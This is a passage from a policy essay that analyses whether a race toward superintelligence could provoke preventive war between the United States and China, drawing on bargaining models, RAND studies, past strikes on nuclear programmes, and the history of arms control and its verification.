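| 5% | 1 | 4 | 1 | Attacks |
| 45% | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Holds back |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 1 | Holds back |

A state attacks if its chance of winning a war is about to fall to 5%, because it can't count on getting anything after this year. If its chance will fall only to 45%, it doesn't attack, because it will still be strong enough next year to demand a fair share. But even a state that is about to lose everything will hold back if it expects a war to do enough damage. The danger of nuclear war could easily raise the expected damage to that level. For example, if a conventional war did 1 unit of damage and had a 4% chance of becoming a nuclear war that did another 100 units, the expected damage would be 5 units.

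This simplified version assumes that the rising state concedes less than it credibly could. Powell's 2006 condition allows for the largest credible concession, which is everything except what the rising state could win by fighting. Peace would then be worth 2.35 to the declining state in the first case and 5.95 in the other two, and it would make the same choices. But with a war cost of 1, it would attack only if its chance of winning were going to drop below about 23%, rather than about 43% in the simplified version.

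Neither figure is close to a strategic monopoly. When war would do little damage, a large but ordinary shift in power can be enough to cause an attack if it happens quickly. In this example, the same fall from 50% to 5% never leads to war when it is spread over nine years in steps of five percentage points, because the declining state can always get a little more by waiting another year than by fighting.

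Powell himself questions how often shifts in power are large enough to prompt an attack. A country that falls behind in wealth or technology can offset part of the loss by spending more on weapons. A country losing the AI race might build more missiles or hide them better, as Fearon expects nuclear powers to do.

### When leaders are unsure

Real leaders would doubt whether the rival's edge is real and whether an attack would stop it, and the formula leaves out both doubts. Suppose a state sees a chance *q* that its rival will gain a decisive edge and leave it with nothing, and expects that otherwise the two will divide the prize equally from next year. Peace is then worth 1 + 4.5(1 − *q*), and the other numbers stay the same.

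| Cost of war | The state attacks if it puts the chance of losing everything above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 or more | It never attacks |

A state that expects to lose little in a war might attack to prevent an AI advantage that it thinks its rival will probably never gain, but a state that expects to lose a lot needs to be nearly sure that its rival would gain one. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks. The table may help to explain why uncertainty could have both effects.

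Chinese leaders may currently think it fairly unlikely that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. IAPS notes that more influential people seem to doubt this in China than in the United States. But it also expects China to follow American progress closely, and thinks the United States probably could not keep technical advances secret. If the models kept improving, Chinese officials would know, and their doubts might not last.

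Doubt about whether an attack would work is a stronger restraint. Suppose the state is certain to lose everything if it waits, but even a victory might not stop the rival's AI for good. If the loss from war is 1, an attack makes sense only if victory has more than a 40% chance of stopping the AI permanently. If the loss is 3, the chance must be above 80%. A strike that delayed the rival by a single year would not be worth even a loss of 1, since it would bring at most one more year's prize, worth 0.9 today.

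### RAND's assessment

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which fear of AGI could lead to preventive war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

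The framework has four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes from the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three have counterparts in the worked example. The fourth makes peace less attractive, because a state that expects to fight anyway will want to do so while it is strong.

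According to the paper, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Slow adoption would reduce the danger, because states that had fallen behind would think they had time to catch up.

The finding about monopolies is surprising, since most of the debate is about a laggard attacking the leader. The formula suggests one reason, which is that a leader has much more to protect. If AI gave the leader a 90% chance of winning a war, and its rival were about to catch up and reduce that chance to 50%, the leader would attack at any cost below 8. The declining state in the first case, whose chance is about to fall from 50% to 5%, would attack only if the cost were below 4. The leader might also expect its AI to make the attack less costly and more likely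 to succeed. A laggard would have to act earlier, before anyone had seen what AGI could do.

Predd and colleagues ran an exercise at RAND that put players in a similar position. The players first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response than the others, as Burdette and Demelash's framework would predict.

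These results come from reasoned scenarios and role play, so they can show what would make an attack more likely but cannot give a reliable probability. Clark describes a resulting dilemma, which is that persuading politicians that AI will be immensely powerful may help them prepare for it but may also make them readier to go to war over it. Like Mazarr, the RAND paper recommends dispersing and protecting data centres, which would make an attack harder to carry out.

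### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

No state has gone to war to stop another state's AI research. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, because the attackers were trying to keep a rival from acquiring a weapon that would change the balance of power.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States attacked Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Iraq did fire missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. But an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq, which was trying to draw Israel into the war.

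*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is a statistical study of when states attacked or considered attacking nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies conflicted. All three conditions would apply to an American decision about a Chinese AI project, including the first, because the two countries fought each other in Korea. But the study covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and China has them, so the results may not carry over.

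The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963, President Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the following month.

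A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia. In the terms of the worked example, American officials expected their chance of winning to stay about the same, so they could wait. The case would not much reassure people who expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive edge, because they expect a much larger shift.

The Soviet Union faced a harder version of the same choice in 1969, when its troops were fighting Chinese troops on the border and China already had a small number of nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack. Even a small, vulnerable arsenal may have made the risk too great, although American disapproval and the start of border talks probably mattered too.

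In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States then bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began after twelve days. The attacks did serious damage, but international inspectors could no longer verify where Iran kept its stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

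A state that attacked an AI programme would face a similar but worse problem, because engineers can copy a model's weights to another country over a network, whereas moving uranium takes lorries and guards. The attacker might destroy the computers its rival needed to train its next model but leave the rival with its best existing model. Researchers would also keep their knowledge, as they did in Iraq, where the government started a secret enrichment programme after Israel destroyed Osirak.

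In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and the conflict did not start over the data centres.

### Two nuclear powers

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but argues that they are unlikely to do so over AI. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously, and may lack the means to eliminate a rival's programme. The paper's main reason is that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

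The paper allows for exceptions. A state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive edge, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. But the Cuban crisis is also evidence for restraint, because President Kennedy rejected the air strike that several advisers wanted and chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to withdraw. Kennedy also had photographs of the missiles, whereas a president worried about a foreign AI project would probably have to rely on disputed estimates.

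Katzke and Futerman consider an attack more plausible because the attacker might hope to keep the war limited. Full nuclear retaliation would threaten its survival as much as the rival's AI does, but it might believe that a cyberattack, or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, would remove the rival's lead without leading to nuclear war. In the worked example, this belief would reduce the expected losses of war from 5 towards 1, which is enough to change the decision of a state that is about to lose everything.

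The attacker would have to predict the victim's response correctly, and Katzke and Futerman do not claim that it would. They point out that retaliation would not be certain, because both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. That uncertainty would also worry the attacker, which would be bombing the homeland of a nuclear power. No state has attacked an AI programme in the United States, Russia or China in this way. Ukraine's strikes on Russian bases and refineries show that a nuclear power may absorb attacks on its territory without using nuclear weapons, but Russia had started that war and was not facing the loss of a technology it considered decisive.

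### Taiwan

A war over AI could also begin outside either power's homeland. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would add to the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

Taiwan's chip factories could give China reasons both for and against a blockade of the island. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a decisive edge, they could blockade Taiwan to cut off much of the supply of new AI chips without striking American territory. This would take effect more slowly than bombing data centres, since chips already installed would keep working, but it might seem less likely to bring nuclear retaliation. However, China would also lose whatever its own companies obtained from Taiwanese factories.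 American leaders would have a further reason to defend the island, so a blockade that China expected to be easy could lead to a large war.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that a war could come before either the US or Chinese government takes AGI seriously. It cites China's rapid military build-up, its special barges for landing troops and its exercises with civilian ferries. The author claims no expertise on China, and preparations for an invasion do not show that Beijing has decided on one. But a war that started for reasons that predate the AI race could still wreck the chip factories on which both countries' AI plans depend. Foreign governments might also struggle to tell how much AI had to do with a Chinese move against Taiwan.

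### Whether the leading state could reassure its rivals

If the problem arises because the rising state cannot bind itself, the remedy would be a promise that its rivals could believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The United States could convince rivals that it would not want to use that power against them, or it could ensure that it would gain little from using it or be unable to.

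The paper describes two obstacles. The first, which it calls the *power shift problem*, is that penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that intentions change. Voters can replace a sincere president, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change the ambitions of whoever holds office.

These obstacles weaken the most obvious measure, a public promise. Governments often keep such promises because breaking them would damage their reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise and break it once it had the advantage.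 Signals that only give information about a government's present intentions have the same weakness, because an aggressive government would gladly accept the sacrifices they required if the reward was world dominance.

*Demonstrating Restraint* rates measures that change what the US government can do or gain as more promising. It uses the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that would make it very difficult or even impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. Its more practical options include using diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how an AI system should behave, and building hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. It also considers changes to how the government chooses staff, controls its own use of AI and decides to go to war. Some of its other ideas depend on technology that nobody has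 built.

How much reassurance a rival needs depends on what it already believes. The paper accepts that its measures would probably fail with a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive edge and want to use it. Real governments are likely to have doubts. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60% chance that such an edge is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a risk of about 22%, which is below the 33% at which a state would attack in the earlier example when the losses from war are set at 1. If the leaders became certain that the United States was about to gain the edge, the risk would rise to 60%, and only the prospect of greater losses from war or a much more believable promise would deter them. Reassurance therefore works best while the edge is still in doubt,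 and Washington would need to begin well before it had one.

A rival that expected to catch up within a few years, or to find another source of strength, might need the promise's protection only until then. Some Americans would object to any concession to an adversary. The paper argues that the United States would be protecting itself from a war, and cites the Cold War, when the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

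An official promise would also have to account for the companies building the technology. When Google's DeepMind laboratory produced AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any person, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power. A promise that covered only the armed forces might therefore do little to reassure Beijing if American companies could still build the systems it feared.

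## What states did with earlier weapons that promised a decisive edge

Modern War Institute notes that experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence to that of the atomic bomb. If the forecast of restraint describes how states generally behave, past governments should have held back from weapons that promised a decisive edge while competing freely in ordinary ones. Six twentieth-century cases provide a rough test.

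### The atomic bomb

American work on the atomic bomb began out of fear of Germany. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. But the German authorities decided against a comparable effort in 1942, and Germany never got far toward building a bomb. Allied intelligence confirmed the German decision only in late 1944, when the American project was well advanced, and the project continued to the first test on 16 July 1945.

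The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project through spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but it did not try to wreck the project or warn Washington to stop. Stalin gave the stolen information to his own scientists, and two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima he set up a crash programme. This is closer to Mueller's "fast follower" strategy than to MAIM, although the two countries were allies against Germany for most of that time, so Stalin had little reason to attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas and leave rival teams close behind.

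From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, the closest any state has come to a strategic monopoly, but this did not let it dictate terms to Stalin. Official American figures put the stockpile at nine weapons in 1946 and 50 in 1948, too few to guarantee victory over the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite the American monopoly. The monopoly may have made him more careful, since he did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

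While it was the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States offered to give them up. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. Under his plan, the United States would surrender its bombs only once international control was working, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first.

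Each side objected to the order of the other's steps. The American Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

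RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz, who summarises the report, also describes work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

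The political scientist Matthew Rendall gives more weight to what leaders believed. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), he examines how states come to adopt and keep a technology that could destroy them. In a forum post summarising the article, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. A fairer offer might have succeeded if Boudreaux and colleagues are right, but on Rendall's account Stalin would probably have refused it too.

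### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion within days. The discovery shocked American officials, because the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. They now had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

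At the end of October, the government's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against a crash programme. Most of them feared that the hydrogen bomb could become "a weapon of genocide", and they thought the atomic stockpile was enough to answer a Soviet one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors, because a state would have to test the bomb and others would detect the test.

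Conditions for restraint on the hydrogen bomb were unusually good. Nobody yet had a workable design, a test was a clear line that every government would recognise, and the leading experts opposed crossing it. Truman nevertheless ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and his advisers told him they could. In the terms of *The Manhattan Trap*, he raced because he expected his rival to race.

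The hydrogen bomb gave no country a lasting edge. The United States tested a 10.4-megaton hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that relied partly on fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a bomb of the more powerful modern type.

Whether Truman could have safely waited to develop the hydrogen bomb is still disputed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet research had also begun before Truman's decision. But the American weapons scientist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States risked little by waiting, since it had many atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. The two views are compatible, since a pause might have posed little risk to the United States even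 if it would not have stopped the Soviet Union.

The American stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Rendall explains such growth partly by the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which people don't agree that a new technology is dangerous until so much depends on it that it is hard to remove. He adds that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. But the risk was sometimes immediate, and President Kennedy put the danger during the Cuban missile crisis at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

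### Missile defence and multiple warheads

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had second-strike forces, which missile defence could weaken. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was planning its own system. Each government could watch the other's work by satellite, because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build.

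On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. They limited these defenses only partly because they feared a decisive edge. The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe had argued in 1968 that cheap decoys could defeat the planned American system, and in August 1969 that system survived in the Senate only by the vice-president's casting vote. The United States opened its single site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

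This case is the best historical support for the claim about AI. Two great powers gave up most of a technology that might have cancelled their nuclear deterrents, but they kept competing in other weapons, one of which also threatened those deterrents. That weapon was the multiple-warhead missile, which the United States had begun deploying in 1970. Each missile could send its warheads to separate targets, so it could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

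The United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets (MIRVs). The United States proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that still allowed tests, which Washington could not have verified. The agreement they signed alongside the ABM Treaty therefore froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973. By 1977 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers.

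Engineers had developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm missile defences. The treaty removed one of the main reasons for having them, but both sides built them anyway. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, points out that Cold War agreements were limited in scope and mostly between Washington and Moscow. China and other nuclear powers usually stayed out, and their arsenals were small enough not to upset the balance.

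### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the programme Star Wars because many of its proposed weapons were lasers and interceptors in space. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to disarm his country. Of the six cases, this is the closest to the one MAIM describes, because a nuclear power feared that a technology nobody had yet built would leave it defenceless.

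The Soviet Union first responded to the US Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") by racing. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), which draws on Soviet documents, describes a large set of missile defence and space weapon programmes that the leadership approved in 1985. Weapons designers had already wanted many of these projects. Soviet scientists meanwhile advised that decoys, extra warheads and other countermeasures would cost far less than copying the Americans. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test spacecraft for an orbiting laser weapon, but it failed to reach orbit.

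The Soviet Union also tried to negotiate. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept its research on space defences in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. Gorbachev then dropped the condition for short- and intermediate-range missiles, and in December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty under which their countries destroyed 2,692 of them. By then the fear had faded. A panel of the American Physical Society judged that year that it would take at least another decade of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam defences could work.

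Fearon's argument about countermeasures therefore has some support from practice. The Soviet Union at first believed that American research threatened its nuclear deterrent and its security, but it did not threaten to sabotage American laboratories. It had several years to study the threat and find cheaper countermeasures, and it stopped insisting that the United States give up the research.

### Biological weapons

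In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for any other country to do the same. His officials considered such weapons unreliable, because their effects depended on the weather, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer states could copy the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing on 10 April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no system of inspections.

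The United States gave up these weapons because it thought they offered too little, and it lost nothing important by giving them up first. The forecast about AI assumes the opposite reason for restraint.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas estimate in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the whole programme employed up to about 65,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,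 defected in 1989.

The Soviet Union hid a huge banned weapons programme for some fifteen years in buildings that looked like ordinary research institutes. But the programme gave it no known power over its rivals. The Soviet government could not threaten anyone with weapons it claimed not to have, and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. Secrecy would be less of a handicap for a state that planned to use a new weapon as soon as it was ready.

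### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 addressed an earlier arms race, in battleships. In 1906 the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* had made every earlier battleship obsolete, and Germany soon began building similar ships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another expensive round of battleship building. Each had a good idea of the others' strength, because battleships take years to build and shipyards are hard to hide. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's instructions to its negotiators, so the United States knew how small a fleet Japan would accept relative to the American one.

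The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers scrapped many ships and agreed to a ten-year pause in building, with a few exceptions. Japan accepted a lower limit partly because it could not afford to outbuild the United States. The Americans and British also promised not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters.

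Competition continued in ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so navies built new ones right up to that size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, and the main naval powers did not agree on totals for cruisers and submarines until 1930. The treaty did not limit aircraft. It capped aircraft carriers, but generously, and let the United States and Japan convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers. Two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

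Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. The treaty had saved a lot of money and probably eased tension in the 1920s. But the signatories had limited the naval weapon they believed was decisive, and aircraft turned out to matter more in the Pacific war.

### How soon the limits came

Most of these weapons were in service long before the main rivals agreed to limit them. The table gives the year each weapon entered service and the first binding agreement that limited its numbers among those rivals.

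| Weapon | Entered service | First binding limit | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | 1906 | 1922 | 16 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1972, on missile launchers | 27 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles | 1970 | 1991 | 21 |
| Missile defence | About 1970 | 1972 | About 2 |

Washington and Moscow agreed to limit multiple-warhead missiles in 1979, but the United States never ratified the treaty. They limited missile defence without the long delays that preceded limits on other weapons. Both countries already had second-strike forces when missile defence appeared, and neither was sure it would work.

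Mutual vulnerability also contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in preventing the weapons from spreading. According to Hatz, they consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI competition stable.

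In these cases, the prospect of a decisive weapon usually started a race. Rivals agreed on limits once they were roughly equal or had begun to doubt that the weapon was worth having, and they then competed in whatever the agreement left out. But there were exceptions. Japan accepted limits although it was the weaker side. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and the Soviet Union raced to develop them after agreeing to ban them. Fear of Star Wars led Moscow to start new programmes, but the two countries never raced to deploy missile defences.

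The sample is also small, and it may be biased. Historians write less about weapons that governments quietly dropped early, so restraint may be more common than the famous cases suggest. Still, MAIM predicts that states will stop rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and no state stopped a project this way in any of the six cases. Supporters of MAIM could reply that earlier rivals lacked today's cyber weapons, and that no earlier weapon would have given its owner as much of an advantage as superintelligence would.

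### How AI differs

Governments controlled nuclear technology from an early stage, but private companies dominate AI development. Truman could have stopped the hydrogen bomb with an order to his own laboratories. A president who wanted to stop superintelligence would have to restrain companies with investors and millions of customers. AI also has many more developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. In Rendall's terms, AI may become hard to remove before people agree on how dangerous it is.

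AI is also useful for much more than war. The naval powers of 1922 saved money by scrapping battleships, but a country that gave up advanced AI might lose medical discoveries and economic growth. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that, for this reason, AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include a race in military AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the nuclear model may still suit AI that could do serious harm, is expensive to acquire and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor.

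A state either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes its position in the world. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts this with AI, whose strategic value increases by degrees. Rivals would therefore find it harder to tell when they had reached parity. They might also have less to fear from any single advance, unless the dominance doctrine is right.

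Several of the works that Hatz reviews point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to make governments agree about its danger. This difference may matter less than it seems because, according to Rendall's summary, governments did not agree about the danger of the bomb when it was new, even though everyone had seen what it could do to a city. Rendall also suggests that the danger from AI could be high over a long period but look small at each step, so developers would always have a reason to take another step.

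The historian Niall Ferguson describes the present as two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Most earlier agreements followed an arms race, and by that pattern limits would come later. But the evidence that China's government is racing to superintelligence is weak, so the United States and China may not yet be in that kind of race.

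AI could differ most from earlier weapons in how fast it advances. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, and the two countries had more than two decades to reach rough parity before they limited their missiles. If fully automated research let a state make years of progress in a few months, its rivals might have no time to catch up, find countermeasures or negotiate as equals. A limit agreed as late as those on battleships or nuclear missiles would then come too late to prevent a decisive edge.

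## Which AI developments states could agree to limit

Limits on AI can prevent a decisive edge only if governments agree on them sooner than they usually did with earlier weapons. Three conditions would make agreement easier. Each side must see a development as a threat to itself, so that it has something to gain from mutual restraint. Outsiders must be able to tell the development apart from ordinary uses of AI. And each state must be able to prove its compliance without revealing secrets a rival could use against it.

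### How inspections can endanger the state that accepts them

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to arm less. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and two rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, which would expose any cheating but also teach them other things, such as how to attack the bases they visited.

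In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than this limit allows, no deal is possible.

A simplified version of their condition shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth *S* to a state. A secret weapons project would cost it *k* and succeed with probability *λ*, and success would be worth *G*. If the project fails, monitors discover it with probability *τ*. The state keeps the deal if

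[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if the project succeeds or monitors discover it. The right side is what the state expects to gain.

For example, let *S* be 10, *k* be 1 and *λ* be 10%. Monitors need about a 33% chance of discovering a failed project if the weapon is worth 50, and about an 89% chance if it is worth 100. Suppose that any inspections good enough to catch more than 60% of failed projects would also show a rival how to destroy the state's missiles. The two sides could then agree to ban the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 100.

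Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would be possible however decisive the weapon was. The monitoring state would learn of any violation at once, so it would be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. The size of the advantage superintelligence might give therefore does not by itself rule out a limit. But the result assumes that a state can respond to cheating as well as it could have without the deal, which might not be true if it had dismissed its AI researchers and let its data centres run down.

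Iraq is their clearest example of how inspections can endanger the state being inspected. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed weapons work and also protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away could cause a similar misunderstanding, because it might be hiding a forbidden project or only protecting its model weights from theft.

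Better equipment can sometimes let states check compliance without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, but then concluded that it could not let Soviet inspectors do the same in America. In later talks, the Americans devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but did not reveal the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

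### Telling forbidden work from ordinary work

Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to AI using work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, on technologies with both military and civilian uses. If outsiders cannot easily tell the two uses apart, a deal needs more intrusive inspections. If armed forces and businesses use the technology everywhere, each inspection exposes more secrets. Limits are least likely to work for a technology with both problems.

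Limits on a technology are harder to verify when it has both civilian and military uses, and when inspecting it would reveal much about the rest of a country's armed forces. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But such plants are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so a visit reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. Satellites came to have both problems in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and by then armies and companies depended on satellites for many kinds of work. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

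AI in general resembles satellites, and Katzke and Futerman think trying to control all of it would fail. They are more hopeful about limiting superintelligence. Developing it would probably take enormous data centres that outsiders could recognise, and no economy depends on it yet because nobody has built it. They suggest that states keep the computers that train the most advanced systems separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors at a training site would learn fewer military secrets.

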